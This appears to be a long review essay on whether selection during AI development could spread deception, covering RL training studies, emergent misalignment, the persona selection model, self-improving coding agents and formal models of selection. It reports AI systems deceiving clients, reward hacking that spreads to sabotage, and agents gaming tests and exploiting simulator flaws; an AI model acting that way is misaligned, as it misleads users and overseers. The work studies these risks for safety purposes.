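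Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 with ProRL, which applied reinforcement learning for much longer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported that the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but levelled off on others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes them as claiming that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead of its base model.

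On competition mathematics, ProRL's training doesn't seem to expand the range of problems the model can solve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) tested the ProRL model on 1,060 new problems and found it 11.4 percentage points ahead of its base model on the first attempt but 2.1 points behind at 128 attempts. This leaves open Liu and colleagues' claim about other kinds of task. Two larger models showed no reliable loss at any number of attempts. Chen Yang also re-examined nine public models at shorter answer limits and, after correcting for multiple testing, found no solid evidence that any of them fell behind its base model as attempts increased. Short limits distort the comparison because base models tend to write longer answers and get no credit for those that are cut off.

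Training also had opposite effects on different problems, which the averages don't show. ProRL's base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On 2% to 3% of problems the base model could solve, training led models to settle on a single wrong answer.

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their base models. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often on problems the base model could sometimes solve. Problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting problems that only the base model solved. Eight attempts is a small number, and of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, just 3.5% held up when Shan Yang sampled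 more answers or read the reasoning.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Training on a mixture of problems mainly improves a model on those it already handles well. Training on hard problems can extend what the model can do, but if it goes on for long, the model forgets how to solve easier ones. This forgetting hides the gains in familiar fields, but they show in unfamiliar ones, where the model has less to forget.

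Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why hard problems teach a model so little. A common training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive $\hat A_i$ makes an answer more likely in future. If every answer in the group is wrong, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

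Training can't reinforce a behaviour until the model produces it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight answers contains at least one success 7.7% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a success. The Avida populations faced the same obstacle when only EQU earned a reward.

Cai and colleagues got around the obstacle with a little help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, the stronger model wrote worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what the student model could solve, before reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

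A model can also gain a new ability by combining old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to reuse partial solutions in arrangements that were absent from their training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model solved 40% of three-part problems after ordinary training, and 69% when its training included two-part problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reasoning built this way counts as a new capability. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

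These results apply to deception only indirectly. When a program checks a sum, there is nobody for the model to deceive. Deception is more likely to be rewarded when another model scores the answers. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, a learned judge is only an approximation, and training can exploit its errors.

Still, the bidding models deceived the client in more than four out of five sessions, so reinforcement learning would have had many examples of deception to reward. Even if it only draws out existing behaviour, it could make this kind of deception more frequent or more effective. Whether it can also create new behaviour matters more for elaborate schemes, such as hiding an aim through months of testing. If a model almost never produces such a scheme, training has to build it from simpler habits that are themselves rewarded, or the scheme has to come from another source.

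Reinforcement learning can build goal-directed behaviour from nothing. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without any human examples. The mathematics experiments used fairly small models, and developers may train future systems for much longer, so the results may not hold for those systems.

### From cheating to a wider pattern

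Rewarding one narrow kind of misbehaviour can also bring out unrewarded kinds. Anthropic reported an example in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, which is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. According to persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a summary of Anthropic's later work, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also produced impulses to sabotage and a desire for world domination.

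In earlier experiments described by Marks and colleagues, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although its training examples were only about code. This effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same. The effect therefore seems to depend on what writing the code implies about the writer.

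Marks and colleagues use the name "persona selection model" for an explanation that several researchers had developed before them. To predict text well, a model has to learn to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. A person who slips a security flaw into someone else's program is probably not a competent, honest helper, so training on such examples strengthens other versions of the Assistant, including malicious ones.

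Measurements of models' internal activity support this. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger when narrow training made the model broadly misaligned. Strengthening or weakening the pattern made the misbehaviour more or less common. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, so it seems to have existed already and been strengthened by the training. Marks and colleagues compare this to the way evolution adapted vertebrate forelimbs for many purposes instead of producing a new limb each time.

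"Selection" here means settling on a character within one model, without competition between copies. But this process affects how quickly selection between models could work. Breeders who select for one trait often change others that share its genes, an effect they call a correlated response. If the traits of a character are linked in a similar way, a developer who rewards cheating may also get deception without ever rewarding deception.

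The developer may see only a rising score on coding tests while the assistant's character changes. But the same link can make the problem easy to fix, because changing a sentence in the training request was enough to prevent the effect in the insecure-code experiments. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the training text improved the resulting assistant's behaviour.

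### Imitation without a stake in survival

Boudry reads deceptive output from language models as imitation by systems with no stake in their own survival. The persona selection model supports the claim that it is imitation. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised to bring snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie, though nobody had trained it to say it owned a blazer. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this.

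The usual reply is that selection acts on behaviour, whatever its source. The Price equation requires a trait and a number of copies, but not the reason an individual has the trait. If a company tries a hundred bidding agents and keeps the ones that bring in the most contracts, it may well keep the ones that lie most effectively.

That reply works only if deception affects what gets copied. Boudry said in the PNAS exchange that a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives. That would be true of Ying's bidders, whose new instructions stayed in place whether or not they won, but not of the company with a hundred agents. The disagreement is partly about how people use AI systems, so studying the models' psychology can't settle it.

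The source of a behaviour affects whether later versions inherit it. A model that plays a con artist in one conversation may play an honest clerk in the next. If the role depends on the wording of the instructions, a copy will deceive only if it receives similar instructions. In Ying's experiment, though, the agent rewrote its instructions, so copying a successful agent together with them would also copy the context that produced the lies.

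Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything a model does. On one view, the model runs the character much as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. On another, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

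Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a character who knows the results and lies. Or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and whose denial is honest. Both methods would misinform users equally, and training would reinforce either one if the misinformation earned a reward. Researchers looking for a character that intends to deceive would find only the first method.

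### Telling a stable disposition from a response to context

A useful experiment would change only the bidders' incentive to lie. Some of Ying's bidders could receive profiles that meet all the client's requirements, and some clients could check claims before choosing. A bidder that deceives strategically should tell the truth when the truth would win, and avoid lies the client can check. One that merely imitates pushy salespeople would probably exaggerate in every case. The original scenarios can't distinguish the two because, by design, no bidder was a perfect match.

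The opposite experiment would keep the incentive and change the setting. Researchers could make hiding a failure equally advantageous in a sales pitch, a laboratory report and a message to a colleague, and see whether the model hides it in all three. This would test plasticity in Lee and McShea's sense. To test persistence, researchers could correct the model partway through a task and see whether it returns to deception later.

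Researchers could also train the behaviour out in one setting and look for it in the others. If it disappears everywhere, a single disposition probably produced it. If it survives elsewhere, the model could have many separate habits, or it could have learned where the penalty applied. Some of the other settings would therefore have to be ones the model couldn't recognise as tests.

Marks and colleagues tested whether a model's preference extends beyond the Assistant's role. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between asking a harmless question about dice (heads) and asking for help with poisoning a city's water (tails). They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, the model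 favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave each side about a 50% chance.

Training had therefore produced a preference that appeared even when the model was writing lines for someone other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that this result doesn't distinguish between three possible explanations: the model itself might have the preference, the Assistant's traits might carry over to other characters, or the model might have learned to predict stories in which events favour the Assistant. A similar test for deception would at least show whether training had made the model deceptive beyond the Assistant's own replies.

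Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. If suppressing one pattern reduces deception in many unrelated settings, the behaviour probably has a common source. Asking the model which of its statements were deceptive is less reliable. Ying's agents identified all their deceptive statements after a revision without advice, but Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of theirs after advice to deceive.

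The effect of selection also depends on whether the behaviour persists through changes of instructions, further training and the move to a successor model. Breeders would call this persistence heritability. If deception disappears whenever a developer rewrites the prompt, its heritability is low, and selection will spread it slowly even if it gives a large advantage.

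## What changes when AI systems design their successors

In several recent systems, another language model or the agent itself rewrites the agent's instructions between generations. The model reads an existing program, proposes a change and submits the result to a test. The variation is therefore directed, whereas the generation counts from Avida and *E. coli* depend on random mutation.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

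A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a small amount of Python code that gave the model its instructions and two tools. The model's parameters never changed. Only the code around it evolved, in a loop with four steps:

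1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

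Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, in which agents make requested changes to Python repositories. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view specific lines of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and have another model choose between them. The changes also helped when a newer model replaced the original. With that model, the evolved code solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting code.

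Each iteration produced one new agent, so 80 iterations are at most 80 generations, and probably far fewer because many agents were side branches. An Avida population of 3,600 produces about 45 times as many offspring in one generation as the whole run did.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, but the archive let the system continue from them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each edit started from the latest working agent, progress was slower. Progress tapered off when the original agent wrote every edit.

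As Boudry objected, people chose the benchmarks. They also chose the rules for picking parents and keeping offspring, and the agents could not change any of these, so this was a breeder scenario. The team found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the evolved agents, but this is only weak evidence about deception, because the agents worked in a sandbox on automatically marked coding tasks and had little to gain by misleading anyone.

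### Editing the editor

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote a fixed procedure that turned test results into an instruction about what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the program, so that an agent could also rewrite the way it rewrites itself. They ran the system for 100 iterations on two tasks at once, predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The median score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 because it failed to answer in the required format, so some of the improvement came from learning the format.

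They then moved the evolved editing procedure to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and prevented it from changing further. Within 50 iterations, it produced agents that scored 0.62 higher than the starting agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original editing procedure typically produced no gain in the same number of iterations. The improvement from each iteration can therefore depend heavily on the procedure that proposes the changes. Similarly, *Pseudomonas* evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated thousands of times as often as before.

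The advantage may be mainly a head start. When both versions could keep improving their editing for 200 iterations, the one with the transferred procedure reached 0.64 and the one starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other systems choose parents differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by the combined performance of its descendants. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) contrasts this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's reliance on benchmark scores. An agent that scores poorly but designs good successors can still get a high rating under the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. It's hard to say what would count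 as a generation in that case.

In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people fixed the tests and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also report preliminary results in which the system improved the rule for choosing parents. If the system could change the tests too, the process would become much less like selective breeding and more like natural selection in an ecosystem.

### Programs that fight

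All of these systems worked towards fixed tests. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs against opponents instead. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, short programs called warriors share one computer memory, and each tries to crash the others and keep running. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and edited the warriors. It started with little knowledge of the game, and the warriors it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average.

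In the first experiment, the team evolved a challenger against each of 294 human-written warriors for 1,000 iterations. Together, the challengers beat or tied with 96.3% of the human warriors. But a single challenger beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, so most were specialized against a particular opponent.

The second experiment had several rounds, each containing many iterations. In every round, the model evolved a new warrior to defeat the champions of all earlier rounds. The team ran this 96 times from different starting warriors, apparently for 20 rounds each, since the runs produced 1,920 archives. Over the rounds, the champions became better at fighting human-written warriors they had not faced before. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not become more similar. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, an account of the work for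 general readers, compares this to birds and bats evolving wings separately. However, the convergence is weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, and full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds if the trend continued.

The warriors became good against unfamiliar opponents even though they were never rewarded for it. This happened because each champion had to cope with a growing list of old opponents, much as Avida's hosts had to cope with parasites that kept their old functions. This supports the idea that varied tests favour general dispositions over narrow tricks. The general disposition here was not very sophisticated, though. The best warriors tended to start many parallel processes, all of which an opponent has to stop, and a program can do that without detecting anything its opponent does.

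### What a directed edit can reach

Suppose a trait needs ten specific changes, none of which helps without the others, and each has a one in a thousand chance of arising by random mutation in a given copy. The chance of getting all ten in one copy is 1 in $10^{30}$. If a model instead chooses the ten changes for their combined effect and gets them all right in one attempt out of twenty, it will need 20 attempts on average. In such a case, the number of generations needed under random mutation is no guide to how many the model would need.

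According to *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), an early paper on model-written mutations, one source of this advantage is that a model can use comments that describe in plain English what a function is supposed to do, while random mutation can't.

A model can also add a whole working part from elsewhere. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, with 100 iterations per run. A language model sorted every edit into types. Edits that added an outside software library were the most likely to raise the score, with an odds ratio of 3.58. This figure is rough because there were only 104 such edits and the sorting was least reliable for this type.

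The best program at the end of a run was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming, whereas Avida's EQU lineage took 111 steps and about 4,400 generations. These counts don't measure the same difficulty, because the coding systems started with working programs and with models already trained on a lot of code.

Most of what these systems did was also less inventive than the word "evolution" suggests. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 mathematics programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numbers, with 24 tests for each program. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the best program from the entire run. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

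Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found an even stronger tendency to return to earlier designs when they removed selection. They asked a model to mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation did not produce comparable repetition. The programs were tiny and the model had no test results to respond to, so a real search would probably explore more widely. Changing the model or the wording of the request affected how fast the chains converged, but nearly all of them converged.

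A directed editor therefore makes some changes far more likely than random mutation would and may make others less likely, so its effect isn't the same as raising the mutation rate. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) found an early example of this trade-off. Model-written edits passed a program's tests up to 75% more often than one kind of random edit, but another kind of random edit led to the best improvement in a step-by-step search. Models have become much better at programming since then.

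When AI systems design their successors, how soon a deceptive strategy appears may depend more on what models tend to write than on how many parts the strategy has. A strategy that is common in human text, such as leaving bad news out of a report, could appear in a single edit, while one that no person has described could take much longer, even if it is simpler.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris models this kind of evolution mathematically. In the usual biological model, a population moves through a space of genotypes by small, reversible mutations. Harris instead uses an infinite tree of programs, in which each program branches to the successors it might design. Each branch has a probability that depends on how the parent program works. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. In the model, people control fitness by deciding which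 successors to run, but they don't control the probabilities of what a program will propose.

What matters in the long run is the success of a program's whole line of descent. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of the population descended from one copy of program $n$ after $s$ generations. Harris defines the lineage exponent as

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. For example, suppose that program A has a fitness of 4 but designs only successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A has four descendants and B has one. By the third generation they are level at four each, and by the tenth B's lineage has 512 members and A's still has four. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rating of agents by their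 descendants is a practical attempt to measure something similar.

Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor that is worse than itself, selection has no effect, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris concedes that this seems odd for an intelligent designer to do, but a temporary fall might be a necessary step towards later success, as it was for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

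Fitness does rise to its maximum under a condition Harris calls locking. Each program must have at least some fixed probability, $\eta$, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes more copies of itself. If, in addition, no reachable program has a fitness above some limit $f^*$, the average fitness of the population approaches $f^*$.

To see why, let $a$ be any target fitness between $(1-\eta)f^*$ and $f^*$. Locked programs with a fitness above $a$ multiply by more than $a$ in each generation, and all their descendants stay in the same group. Programs with a fitness of $a$ or less multiply by at most $a$. Unlocked programs above the target lose at least a fraction $\eta$ of their offspring to the locked group, so the number left outside it grows by a factor of at most $(1-\eta)f^*$, which is also below $a$. The locked group's share of the population therefore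 approaches 100%.

If each program has a probability $\eta$ of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, that guarantees only that the long-run geometric average of fitness is at least $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the maximum fitness. With $\eta$ at 0.1, this is a tenth of the maximum. Reliable copying preserves the fitness gains of earlier generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive has a similar effect, although its old agents stay available as parents without multiplying.

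### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. He assumes that a program's capability doesn't affect how deceptive its successors are, and that its deceptiveness doesn't affect how capable they are. With locking and a limit on fitness, both parts approach their highest reachable values, because the sum can't reach its maximum unless both parts do.

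In a hypothetical example, capability contributes 1.0 or 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception contributes 0 or 0.3. All four combinations start out equally common, and every program copies itself perfectly.

| Program | Fitness | Share at the start | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 1.0 | 25% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 1.3 | 25% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
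| More capable, honest | 1.5 | 25% | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| More capable, deceptive | 1.8 | 25% | 83.1% | 97.3% |

The theorem concerns the infinitely long run and doesn't give a number of generations. That number grows a lot as systems become more capable, because a fixed deception bonus is added to capability's contribution and becomes relatively smaller. When capability contributes 1.5, a deception bonus of 0.3 is a 20% advantage, and deceptive programs that start at 1% of the capable ones outnumber the honest ones after 26 generations. If capability later contributes 15 and deception still adds 0.3, the advantage is 2% and the same change takes 233 generations. Deception might instead become a greater advantage as systems become more capable, but Harris's assumption of independence rules that out.

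Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AI systems don't communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what other systems and people do. They can't merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems. People don't respond to the systems' behaviour either, so an overseer who discovers deception never reduces its payoff. This last omission is serious for strategic traits such as deception, which the model treats only as a second source of points. Designs in the model also never return to an earlier state. This fits today's coding systems poorly because they often restore deleted code, although the mathematics can treat a returning program as a new point on the tree.

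Harris provisionally advises allocating computing power by automated performance tests, without human judgement. He accepts that systems may still exploit flaws in such tests, but argues that selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular. That seems right, but the Avida organisms that played dead did so under a fully automated test, so behaving differently when tested can be an advantage even without a human judge.

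He also warns that high average fitness doesn't help much if one bad program could cause a catastrophe, even when nearly all the others are close to maximum fitness.

### Where an unintended strategy could come from

Random mutation is undirected, so given enough time it will produce changes that nobody would want. A model designing its successor to get a higher coding score has no obvious reason to give it a desire for survival. This is the strongest point in favour of Boudry and Friederich's view that intelligent direction makes evolution less dangerous. Every system described above mostly improved at what its designers were measuring.

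An unwanted strategy could still arise as a side effect of something useful. Without being told to, the agents in *Hyperagents* built a tracker for their scores and a memory where they recorded what had gone wrong in earlier generations and what to try next. Both helped with the assigned task. But a memory that successors read could also pass on a disposition to mislead, as the rewritten instructions of Ying's bidders could.

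A flawed test could also reward it. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored a sample of competitive programming runs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's rating fell by 1,610 points on the hidden tests even though its public score had improved. Kumar and colleagues had to patch their Core War simulator because model-written warriors exploited flaws in it, for instance by producing extremely large numbers. None of this gaming required a model of what an overseer believes, but it does suggest that directed variation will quickly find any loophole in a test, since a model can work out where to look. *Hyperagents* kept its final test tasks away from the agents, but acknowledges that they could still have gamed the training scores.

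The remaining possibility is that the model proposing the changes aims for the strategy itself, in which case selection might hardly matter. If the model adds a trait to 5% of the successors that lack it in each generation and never removes it, most of the population will have the trait after 14 generations, even if it brings no advantage. In the Price equation, this whole increase comes from the copying term. Conversely, a model that removes a trait often enough can eliminate it even while selection favours it.

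The editor's own dispositions can therefore outweigh a moderate selective advantage, and if one model writes all the edits in a population, there is no independent editor to correct it. Developers can at least inspect the edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which stores every change as readable code with a record of which agent made it. Zhang and colleagues left for future work a version in which agents would also retrain the underlying model. Reviewers would find those changes much harder to check, because nobody can yet read changes to a model's parameters the way a programmer reads changes to code.

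## How many rounds of selection AI systems go through, and what each can achieve

No matter who writes the edits, some process has to select which of the resulting systems to keep. If Boudry is right that a drive for self-preservation takes thousands of generations of blind selection, then the number of rounds of selection of any kind that AI systems go through matters. That number could be anywhere from a handful to several million, because people use the word "selection" for at least five different processes in AI development.

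### Training updates and episodes

For most of its training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In each update, the training program works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right token more likely, then moves all the parameters a little in those directions. An update resembles a generation in that each version of the model starts from the last one and usually does slightly better.

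But the versions don't compete. There is only one at a time, so there is no covariance between trait and fitness, and all the change is in the copying term of the Price equation. An update also adjusts billions of parameters at once, each according to its own estimated effect on the error, so it wouldn't make sense to convert updates into generations at a fixed rate.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to selection. An episode is one attempt at a task, followed by a reward. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps. In each step it answered 32 questions 16 times each, which makes 5.3 million episodes in total. Training favours the better of the 16 answers to each question, but the answers have no offspring. Instead,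 training slightly changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so rewarding an algebra proof could alter how it writes a letter.

### Choosing what to release and what to use

Before a release, a developer may compare candidate models that trained on different data, had different reward settings or stopped training at different points. Each comparison is a round of selection among whole models. The next model may start from the chosen model's parameters, or it may start from random ones and reuse only the code, data and methods. With a random start, a disposition that arose by chance in the chosen model would disappear, but one that the reward settings produced would probably come back.

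Between the start of 2026 and 22 September, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Together, the two companies averaged one release every 19 days, compared with one every 73 days in 2023. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more.

A single line of models goes through rounds of selection more slowly than the industry as a whole. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about one every two months. If each release counted as a generation, a trait with a twofold advantage would need seven generations, or a little over a year, to go from 1% to a majority. A thousand generations would take 160 years. The true number of rounds is higher because developers also compare models internally, though they rarely publish how many they compare.

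After release, customers choose which models to use. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports, based on data from the web-hosting company Vercel, that the half-life of a model was six weeks and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. If a model's traffic kept halving at that rate, about 5% would be left after half a year.

This turnover is very fast, but it amounts to selection only when customers prefer some models to others of about the same age and developers then build on the popular ones. If every model loses its users at the same age, whatever its traits, customers' choices don't affect which traits become common.

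It's doubtful that customers can distinguish finely between models. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days at the start of September 2026, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), citing CNBC. Companies had to spend time and money comparing prices and abilities, and the head of one AI start-up called "model fatigue" a real problem. Buyers who tire of comparing models and choose by price alone hardly select for or against honesty.

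### Family trees of open models

The closest thing AI models have to a biological family tree is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone can download a published model, fine-tune it (train it further) and upload the result with a note of its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One family, which began with IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members and spanned five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and the rest quantized (compressed to run on cheaper hardware). Only two of the 18 had children of their own.

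If each child model changed at random, siblings would differ from one another about twice as much as from their parent. But Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Developers seem to push models in the same directions, and much of the change therefore comes from directed variation.

The study's "genes" were mostly labels, such as a model's licence, languages and task, so it doesn't show how models inherit behaviour. The licence changed in 15% of cases, usually to a more permissive one, and sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. A developer can therefore set conditions for its model's descendants and fail to enforce them. This supports Müller and colleagues' view that open models have no single breeder, though Boudry could still answer that a person wanted each of these changes.

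| Process | What varies | What the next round inherits | Who selects | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates | Nothing, since one model changes | All the parameters | Nobody | None, however many updates |
| Reinforcement-learning episodes | Answers to the same question | A small change to shared parameters | A scoring program or model | 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| Choice before release | Candidate models | Parameters, or only code, data and methods | The developer | At least one per release, if there are several candidates |
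| Customers' choice | Released models | Whatever developers decide to keep | Users and companies | Continuous |
| Fine-tuning of open models | Published descendants | The parent's parameters, with changes | Anyone who builds on a model | Five generations in the Granite family |

### Measuring selection in bits

A round of selection that keeps the best of a thousand variants can achieve more than one that keeps the better of two. Picking one of $N$ equally likely variants gives $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so choosing among 16 gives 4 bits.

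In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how improbable the result of selection would be by chance. Without selection, a gene version with a share $p_0$ of the population has a chance $p_0$ of eventually taking over. Selection that makes its takeover certain therefore supplies $\log_2(1/p_0)$ bits, or about 10 bits for a version that starts with a share of one in a thousand.

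This information has a price. Suppose carriers of the better version grow faster than the rest by a rate $s$, so that their share changes at the rate $dp/dt = sp(1-p)$. At any moment, the population grows more slowly than a population of carriers alone would, by $s(1-p)$. Geneticists call this shortfall the load. Over the whole takeover it adds up to

$$\int s(1-p)\,dt = \int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

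The total load does not depend on the advantage $s$, because a larger advantage raises the load per generation but shortens the takeover in proportion. Dividing the total load by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits, so each unit of load corresponds to 1.44 bits. Kimura put the load at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation and about $10^8$ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

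Robert Worden arrived at a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in 2022 in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. If a pair has $N$ offspring and the population stays the same size, two of the offspring survive on average, so selection can supply at most about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits of information per generation. The forum post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of 16 offspring, for which the limit is 3 bits. This limit applies to all of an organism's traits combined.

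The limit is a long-run average, so evolution can exceed it over short periods. Worden notes that if moles had lost their eyes but kept the genes for building them, a descendant could regain eyes within a few generations. *Pseudomonas* regained its flagella in a similar way.

### What recombination adds

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay showed that sexual populations can gain information much faster than asexual ones, at least in a simple model. Each genome has $G$ positions, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Without recombination, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, as expected when half survive. With recombination, it can gain on the order of $\sqrt G$ bits per generation.

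Suppose $G$ is 10,000 and each position is right or wrong at random. The number of right positions then has a standard deviation of 50, so the fitter half averages 40 more right positions than the whole population. Their offspring have the same average. Mixing the parents' genes restores much of the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain.

Worden calls the model irrelevant to real organisms, because the parts of a protein or an eye have to fit together and their benefits don't simply add up. This is a good objection to applying MacKay's speed to complex traits, but it doesn't support the old limit for traits that many genes each affect slightly and separately, such as the oil content of maize.

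Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. The information a population gains in one generation is at most $kN$ times the expected value of

$$C = \sum_g x_g\, w_g \log_2 w_g$$

where $N$ is now the size of the population, $k$ is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, $x_g$ is the share of type $g$ and $w_g$ is its relative fitness. If the fitter half reproduces, $C$ is 1 bit. If only the best of 16 does, $C$ is 4 bits.

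The older limits lacked the factor $N$. Selection influences the choice of every parent, and if it acts weakly on each gene, those choices can add up to far more information than $C$. But when selection is so strong that one type takes over immediately, every choice supplies the same information and the population gains only $C$.

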